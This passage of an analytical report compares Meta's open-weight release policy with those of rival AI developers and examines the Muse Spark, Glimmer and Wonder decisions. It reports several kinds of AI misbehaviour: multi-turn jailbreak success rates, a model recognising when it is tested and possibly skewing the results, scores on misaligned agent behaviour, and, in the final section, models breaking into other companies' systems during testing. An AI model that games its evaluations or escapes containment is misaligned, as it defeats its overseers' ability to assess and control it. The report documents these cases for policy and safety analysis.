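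A rough calculation shows how much irreversibility matters. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose that a model brings four units of benefit a year for five years. If a complete route to harm exists, it also causes 100 units of harm a year. A closed developer notices after six months and blocks the route, but an open developer cannot do so. If *q* is the chance that the route exists, the expected results are:

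| Release | Benefit | Expected harm | Worthwhile on average if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 20 | 50 × *q* | *q* is below 40% |
| Open-weight | 20 | 500 × *q* | *q* is below 4% |

If publishing the weights doubled the benefit, the open-weight limit would still be only 8 percent. The calculation favors the closed developer because it leaves out the chance that the developer may not notice the harm or may fail to stop it. It also leaves out any help the open developer gives defenders. Still, an open developer needs to be much surer than a closed one that no route to harm exists. Unproven dangers should therefore matter more to Meta than to its rivals, yet in 2025 it was Meta that complained about time spent on "theoretical risks".

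#### How far the approaches overlap

Closed-model developers already connect abilities to harm. Anthropic's first threshold concerns help with making and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, so a high score on a biology exam would not meet it. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons to match the threat it had in mind more closely. Google DeepMind defines its first level for weapons by the additional harm it would expect in specified scenarios.

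OpenAI uses nearly the same criteria as Meta to choose which risks to cover. It asks whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's 2025 list had four of these, with "catastrophic" in place of "severe", and included measurability in its definition of "plausible". OpenAI published its version about ten weeks after Meta's.

Meta tests capabilities throughout. Its 75 percent threshold for simple hacking challenges and its two-hour software check for loss of control are effectively capability thresholds, though Meta doesn't call them that. But crossing either one leads first to more tests.

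On loss of control, Meta also accepts the main argument for acting early. It starts from the loss of a means of control, such as monitoring, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. It does not list the possible catastrophes because it thinks many of them are not reasonably foreseeable. Some of its tests count against a model if staff merely "cannot rule out" that it can evade detection. OpenAI also used the phrase "cannot rule out" about Astra.

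Meta and Anthropic both try to measure whether AI progress is speeding up substantially. Meta suggests tracking how quickly models master new benchmarks. Progress would count as accelerating if, within 18 months, models reached the top of at least two of the latest benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's publication. This measure is more concrete than Anthropic's doubling, but it depends on how hard the benchmarks are.

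Meta is right that a capability threshold can be badly drawn, as its nuclear example shows. But it has not shown that its rivals' main thresholds have this fault, because most of them already describe the harm. The frameworks differ more importantly in how much doubt is enough to trigger action, and in whether a competitor's release can lower a model's rating before anyone has to justify it.

### What closed developers say about open weights

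OpenAI has never claimed that publishing weights is always wrong. In 2024 it told the US government that open-weight releases and API access are both useful ways to make AI beneficial. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online Q&A that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, it gave several of the reasons Meta gives for releasing weights. It said that developers could customise the models and run them on their own equipment, and that smaller organisations and people in poorer countries could use them without paying for a hosted service. It also said that researchers could study them and that American open models would help spread democratic values. OpenAI warned, however, that it could not recall the models and that attackers could retrain them.

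OpenAI published the weights only after concluding that even a maliciously retrained version of the model stayed below its High capability threshold. A developer can therefore use a capability threshold to decide whether to release weights, if it applies the threshold to the model that an attacker could make. Because OpenAI judged that the model lacked the abilities that would make a complete route to catastrophe a serious concern, it did not need to show that no such route existed.

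Google gives similar reasons for its Gemma models, a family of small open-weight models it launched in February 2024. It said they would help outside developers and researchers build on the work behind Gemini, its closed flagship. In its technical report on the first Gemma models, Google acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible, but argued that the effect on overall risk would be negligible because more capable systems were already available. This marginal-risk argument was convincing for small models in 2024, but Google could not make it about a model that was more capable than any other available.

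Because Gemma 3, released in March 2025, was better at science and mathematics than earlier versions, Google also tested whether it could help people make harmful substances, and reported a low risk. Google therefore relied on what the model could do as well as on what was already public.

Anthropic has kept the weights of its Claude models private. Amodei said in a 2025 interview that he regarded open source as a "red herring" in competition between AI companies. He said that he cared about how good a new model was, and that large models have to run in expensive data centres whether or not their weights are public. This is a reasonable point about business but a weaker reply to Meta on safety or access, because several hosts can run an open model and no single company can withdraw it from all of them. His later call for the same mandatory tests for open and closed models addresses safety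 more directly.

In these releases, OpenAI and Google each kept their best model closed and published the weights of a weaker one that they judged unable to cross their thresholds. Their record therefore supports publishing weights in some cases, but gives little support to publishing those of a model that is safe only as long as its safeguards work.

### What independent reviewers found

*Common Elements*, METR's comparison of safety policies, quotes the passages on each common feature and groups them by subject, but gives no grades. It shows how much the companies' promises have in common, but not whether the companies keep them or whether they would be enough.

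For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on evidence for 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The institute's head has criticized Zuckerberg's essay, but the panel set the grades.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looked more narrowly at how companies manage risk. In ratings published in mid-2025, it compared their policies with practice in other dangerous industries and assessed how well each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and assigns responsibility for them.

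| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 (an A is worth 4.0) | SaferAI, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | 20% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | 22% |

Meta does badly in both assessments, but it is far behind Google DeepMind in the index and slightly ahead in SaferAI's ratings. This may be partly because SaferAI concentrated on written risk management, where Meta's explicit scenarios could help it, while the index covered the company's conduct much more widely. No company did well, and SaferAI gave even Anthropic barely a third of the available marks.

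Open release probably lowered Meta's grades somewhat. The July 2025 edition of the index, in which Meta also got a D, included an indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which a company that publishes its weights can hardly do well on. SaferAI's criteria include measures to contain a model and protect it from theft. But these were a small part of each assessment, and the panel graded whole areas on its own judgement, so nobody can calculate how many points Meta lost for openness. A company can meet most of the other criteria, such as publishing test results, protecting whistleblowers and planning for more dangerous systems, whether or not it releases weights. xAI, whose leading models were closed when the December edition came out, also got a D.

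All these grades predate Meta's April 2026 rules, in which it promises to publish test results and protect employees who report violations. They also predate Anthropic's decision to make its promise to pause depend on its competitors, so the gap between the companies' written policies may have narrowed.

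## Has Meta's conduct followed its stated reasons?

Meta's releases from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder are mostly consistent with its framework, but commercial motives explain most of them equally well. Muse Spark Open is the release that most needs a public safety case, and Meta appears not to have published one. In April 2026, Meta rated the first Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied, and six months later it released the weights of a newer version.

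### Llama 4

In April 2025, two months after publishing the framework, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Under the framework's rules at the time, Meta could release them only if their risk was moderate.

Meta reported its findings in the model card, a document that developers publish with a model to describe it. For cyberattacks, its staff worked out which abilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta described tests designed by experts but did not state the result. It gave no scores for either field and named no risk level, so readers had to infer from the release that the rating was moderate. This broke no commitment, because Meta did not promise to publish such results until 2026.

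Llama 4 was also an easy case because a model well behind its competitors is unlikely to be the first to make a catastrophe possible, and ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that the Llama family lagged behind the rest of the industry. Meta held back a third and much larger model, Behemoth, which it had announced while the model was still in training. Press reports attributed that decision to disappointing performance rather than danger.

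### The memo and the earnings call of July 2025

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a memo called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

This was less of a retreat than many readers thought. In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it became irresponsible. The 2025 framework also barred release at two of its three risk levels.

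The bigger change came on that day's call with investors, where Zuckerberg gave two reasons unrelated to catastrophe for withholding models. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors. He also raised safety concerns, and said Meta would keep releasing some models and withholding others, as it always had.

Neither reason appears in the framework, though both are consistent with it. The framework sets out when Meta must not release a model but never requires it to release one, so a closed release is not by itself evidence that Meta found the model dangerous.

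The worry about competitors contradicts Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024, in which he argued that AI would stay so competitive that giving away any one model would not give away a large advantage. In January 2025, between the letter and the call, the Chinese company DeepSeek published versions of Llama that it had trained on the answers of its own model, R1. Meta's work had become part of a rival's product, as an open release permits.

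Model size has been a poor guide to what Meta would do. Muse Spark Open has about twice as many parameters as the 400 billion in Llama 4 Maverick. Meta could answer that it made the new model practical by adapting it to run on a pair of desktop computers, but that also means Meta can overcome the obstacle of size when it wants to.

### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its assistant, Meta AI. It offered some customers a private preview of the API and hoped to open later versions, according to Fortune's *Meta unveils Muse Spark* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, later cited biological and other safety tests as a reason for keeping the weights private. Under the framework, he is one of the two officers who rate a model and approve its deployment.

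The test results partly support him. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to the chemical and biological threat scenarios without safeguards, so it rated the model high risk. With safeguards, Meta rated it moderate risk or lower and approved it for Meta AI.

#### Acceptable in an app, unacceptable as a download

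These two ratings explain how a model can pass and still be unfit for open release. Meta relied on refusals, on systems that detect and deter people who keep trying to misuse the model, and on long-term monitoring of users' behaviour, none of which reliably protects a downloaded copy.

Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon (the numbers are invented). In the app, refusals stop 90 of them and account bans stop nine more, so one gets help. If the weights are public, one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the result, and all 100 can get help. The rating before safeguards is therefore more relevant for a downloadable model, and Muse Spark's was high.

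The refusal scores are also weak evidence of how a downloaded copy would behave. Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98 percent of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, far above the framework's illustrative minimum of 80 percent. But Meta tested the deployed system with its surrounding protections, and even an unmodified copy of the model may score lower without them.

The model was easier to persuade to break its rules in longer conversations. In a more general test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before the launch.

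Meta had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of Muse Spark by filtering its pretraining data, and it credited the model's strong refusals partly to this filtering. Developers filter pretraining data before there is a model to test, so the version rated high had presumably already been trained on filtered data. If so, filtering alone had not made Muse Spark safe enough to publish.

#### What the safety explanation leaves open

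The report's conclusion concerns deployment within Meta AI. That is a good reason to assess the model separately before any open release, but it does not show that Meta did so and that the model failed.

Meta's results also contain an argument for the other side. Staff tested the model on "bottlenecks", the steps that would otherwise stop or slow a real attacker, and compared it with three open models that they did not name:

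| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on operations. Based on those two measures, someone judging by marginal risk could have argued in April that publishing Muse Spark would add little risk, although the chemical result would have been harder to dismiss.

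Meta rated the model high risk even though a competitor's open model had similar ability on two of three tests. The framework doesn't make clear whether such a model can lower the rating of Meta's own. In this case it didn't, which fits the more cautious reading of the rules.

The timing is harder to reconcile with safety as the main reason. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that senior members of Meta's new AI laboratory, including Wang, had discussed moving from open to closed models. In December, Bloomberg reported that Meta's next big model, codenamed Avocado, might be closed so that the company could sell access to it. Muse Spark, released the next spring, appears to be that model. Meta was therefore considering a closed release months before it could have had the final test results. Wang's reason may still be true, since a company can have two sufficient reasons for the same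 decision, but the idea of a closed release probably did not come from the tests.

#### The other two risk domains

Biology was the main problem. Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in a standard hacking test on its first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of the scenarios in a harder test.

The model also got that rating for loss of control, but by a narrower margin on one measure. It scored 47.7 percent on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents, where the framework's illustrative limit is 50 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4. Muse Spark scored 89.1 percent on honesty, well above the minimum of 40.

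Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had studied. Meta followed this up and found that this recognition had some effect on the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently strategic model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

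Meta kept assessing its closed models as it changed them. The separate *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several agents work on a problem together, and ties the risk rating to the mode's use "as a chat interface within Meta AI". In July, Meta assessed Muse Spark 1.1 and again judged the risk moderate or lower after safeguards. For closed releases, the company has done much of what its 2026 rules promise and has published unflattering results. The main weakness is that it publishes slowly. The full Muse Spark report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, and such a delay would matter more for an open release.

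### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer was Meta's first open-weight release under the 2026 framework, but the framework's rules for dangerous models did not apply to it. Meta made the 30-billion-parameter model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta explains that Glimmer falls outside its definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Staff rated its risk anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and found it moderate or lower in all three domains.

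Meta tested Glimmer for chemical and biological risk. The table compares the results with those Meta reported for the first Muse Spark and those for Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model that Meta included for context.

| Test (percent correct) | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
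| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 49.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 85.6 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 80.2 | 81.9 |

Glimmer did worse than both larger models on every test, and about as well as other open models of its size. It was also rated moderate or lower on the bottleneck tests. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This is a sound use of marginal risk, because the weights of Kimi K3, the more capable model, were already public.

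Glimmer is much easier to run than Kimi K3, however. One version is a 17-gigabyte file that fits on a good home graphics card, and the page offering the compressed versions showed 136,783 downloads in a month. Kimi K3's higher scores are therefore not quite enough to determine how much Glimmer adds.

Staff did not test Glimmer separately in the other two domains, but inferred its ratings from Muse Spark's on the grounds that Glimmer is broadly weaker. That reasoning works fairly well for hacking, where a weaker model can usually do less damage. But Meta had also counted monitoring among the protections for Muse Spark, and it cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded.

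The inference is weaker for loss of control, which partly depends on how a model tends to behave. A less capable model isn't necessarily more honest or less inclined to misbehave. Muse Spark was only 2.3 points inside the limit on the test of misaligned agents, so Glimmer could be weaker at every task and still fail it. The overall rating is probably right, because a small model has little ability to escape anyone's control, but Meta could have run the test on Glimmer before publishing the weights.

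### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is the harder case. Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, according to a SiliconANGLE report relayed in عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). ETV Bharat quotes Meta calling these measures "strong safeguards".

A newer and presumably stronger version of a model that Meta had rated high risk before safeguards would clearly count as Frontier AI under the April rules. The framework therefore required the full open-release tests and an updated risk report. Meta said the model had passed its release criteria, but it does not seem to have published a report with the evidence, even though it cannot withdraw this version. Its detailed public reports cover versions it can withdraw. The closest is for Muse Spark 1.1, an earlier version that Meta rated with the safeguards of a closed release.

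Meta might have reached a satisfactory rating by relying on the extra safety training, which would be weak grounds for one. Or it might have removed more of the dangerous knowledge, in which case a retrained copy should do worse on the biology tests than the first Muse Spark did.

Meta could also have reasoned that equally capable weights were already public. Its own numbers lend this some support. Kimi K3 beat the first Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the table and was within two points on two more, though Meta reported the scores in two documents some months apart, so small differences mean little. But these scores are for the first Muse Spark, not version 1.2. And in April, the existence of a similar open model had not lowered Muse Spark's rating. If it did so in October, Meta changed how it applies its test and should explain why.

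The new model may also be useful in ways that written tests miss. According to Hugging Face's technical description, it accepts images, audio and video, so an amateur could in principle show it a failed experiment instead of describing one. It is unclear whether this would help novices in a laboratory.

There is little independent evidence so far. Wang's description of Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model is the company's own claim. According to عرب 48's summary of Meta's test table, the model scored 76.4 on a programming test, behind Kimi K3's 85, but came out ahead on a test of choosing and using software tools. These figures measure usefulness. Independent tests of what the model can do after someone retrains it for biology or hacking do not seem to have appeared in the first weeks, though anyone with enough equipment can now run them.

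### Muse Wonder

On 12 October, Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later, it released Muse Spark Open.

Wang told Bloomberg, according to TechCentral.ie, that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to continue offering good open alternatives. Security is a plausible reason here, because Meta could not rule out that Wonder, without safeguards, posed a high chemical and biological risk. The framework implied keeping the weights private unless Meta could find protections that worked on other people's machines.

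"Performance" is harder to interpret. Wang may have meant that a very large model runs well only in Meta's data centres, or that the model's quality gives Meta an advantage it wants to keep. Zuckerberg had made both points to investors, the first when discussing size and the second when discussing competitors.

Wang described a general practice of keeping the best model closed because it is the best, even if it is harmless. Under the framework, Meta decides according to each model's risk. Meta can follow both at once, but Wang's practice is in tension with Zuckerberg's warnings about companies that keep their most powerful models to themselves. Meta does sell access to Wonder through its API, but the companies he was criticising also sell access to their models.

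### Which motive explains which decision

| Decision | Safety | Revenue | Competition with Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 4 | Fits the cyber finding; Meta stated no chemical or biological result | Fits, since Meta was not yet selling access | Fits |
| Close Muse Spark | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Open Muse Glimmer | Fits | Fits, since a small model takes few sales from a large one | Fits |
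| Open Muse Spark Open | Unclear without a risk report | Fits once Wonder is on sale | Fits |
| Close Muse Wonder | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

Revenue could explain every row in the table, but partly because it can explain almost any decision after the fact. A company can make money by selling a model or by giving one away to attract developers. Looking at what changed is more informative.

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could release its models openly because selling access to them was not its business. By 2026 Meta was in that business, and *Life After Llama*, from the training company DeepLearning.AI, interpreted the private API preview as a sign that Meta was preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. The Decoder pointed to pressure from Meta's spending. In January 2026 Meta had told investors to expect $115 billion to $135 billion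 of capital spending that year, mostly because of AI.

Meta has not tried to charge as much as it can. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Meta Sparks A Price War*, reports that Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most of its peers and that Zuckerberg complained about other laboratories' "very high margins". Meta can subsidise its models with advertising, so it may care more about weakening its rivals' businesses than about profit from the API. Giving away a good model also puts pressure on rivals' prices, which could explain why Meta sells one model cheaply and publishes another.

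The order of events in October also favours a commercial explanation, because Meta published Muse Spark Open once it had a better model to sell. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.2 was still Meta's most advanced model on the market in August, when the company announced its plan to open it. By the time the weights came out, Wonder had overtaken it. A safety policy could cause a similar delay, since a developer may wait until others have published equally capable models. That delay would depend on what those models can do, while a commercial delay would depend on when Meta's next product is ready, but one release is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

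#### Competition with Chinese models

The aim of keeping America ahead in open source explains Meta's return to open weights better than safety does. In his August essay, quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Zuckerberg argues that America and its allies should lead an open source ecosystem that will account for much of the world's use of AI. He complained that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and wanted policy to reduce that disadvantage. Wang wants the centre of open source development to remain in the United States. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes that.

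Competition with Chinese developers cannot explain why Meta closed Muse Spark in April, when those developers already led in open weights and the United States would have gained most from a strong alternative. It also cannot explain why Wonder is closed. If Meta cared only about beating Kimi and Qwen, it would have published its best model rather than its second best, which trails Kimi K3 at programming by Meta's own figures.

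#### Licences that limit large hosts

A licence can reduce the conflict between openness and revenue. Under the Llama licences, from Llama 2 in 2023 to Llama 4, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed Meta's permission to use it. Most developers never noticed this condition, but it covered the largest technology companies. Explaining its purpose to investors in July 2023, Zuckerberg said that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google were going to resell Llama, Meta should get part of the revenue.

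The licence condition helps to explain how Meta could publish the weights of its best models in the Llama years without giving them free to its biggest rivals. Meta could have published Muse Spark under the same terms in April, but it kept the model closed. Its reasons may have been commercial. Perhaps the terms no longer protected Meta enough, since a small hosting company with few users of its own could legally offer the model more cheaply than Meta does, and a foreign competitor might ignore the licence. Or the biological results may have prevented release, since no licence term deals with them.

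Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, does not restrict large companies. Meta gave up little by dropping that restriction, because people can run Glimmer on a laptop and have less need to rent it. Most people will rent Muse Spark Open from a host, and large hosts including Google and Amazon already offer it. If those hosts pay Meta, its open release would be partly a source of revenue.

TechCentral.ie suggests that Meta is also motivated by European law, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. The exemption could matter for Glimmer, but it explains less about Muse Spark Open because it does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. A model that competes with the world's leading open models may well fall into that category.

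None of these decisions required Meta to put safety ahead of something it clearly wanted. Both the safety results and Meta's wish to sell access favored closing Muse Spark and Wonder. A better test would be a model that Meta had strong commercial reasons to publish but withheld because a retrained copy proved too dangerous. Muse Spark Open might have been such a test, but only someone who has seen the retrained version's results could tell whether the decision was close.

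### The break-in of August 2026

In August 2026 it became public that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing. The incident mainly concerns how well developers control models before release, though critics of Zuckerberg's essay cited it against him.

This did not require anyone to download the weights. Whoever runs a test controls the model's machine, accounts and internet connection, so they can block its access to outside systems, watch what it does and stop it. If the model reaches another company anyway, those controls have failed, and they could fail in the same way for a model that Meta never intends to publish. OpenAI's models were closed when its agents broke into Hugging Face a month earlier.

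Meta's 2026 framework counts internal use as deployment, so it covers the incident, but its rules fit the incident poorly. The cyber scenarios mostly concern people who use a model to attack someone, and the loss-of-control outcomes concern Meta's ability to evaluate and monitor its models. A model that breaks into the wrong company while its developer is monitoring it, or could have been, doesn't clearly fit either category.

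The incident is evidence that Meta's models can break into at least some real systems, although its significance depends on how well defended the company was and how much help the model had. It also suggests caution about leaving containment to users, as open release does. In Glimmer's model card, Meta recommends that developers require a person to confirm irreversible actions when an agent can affect the real world. That is good advice, but most people who download a model have less experience containing one than Meta, whose own test still ended with a break-in.
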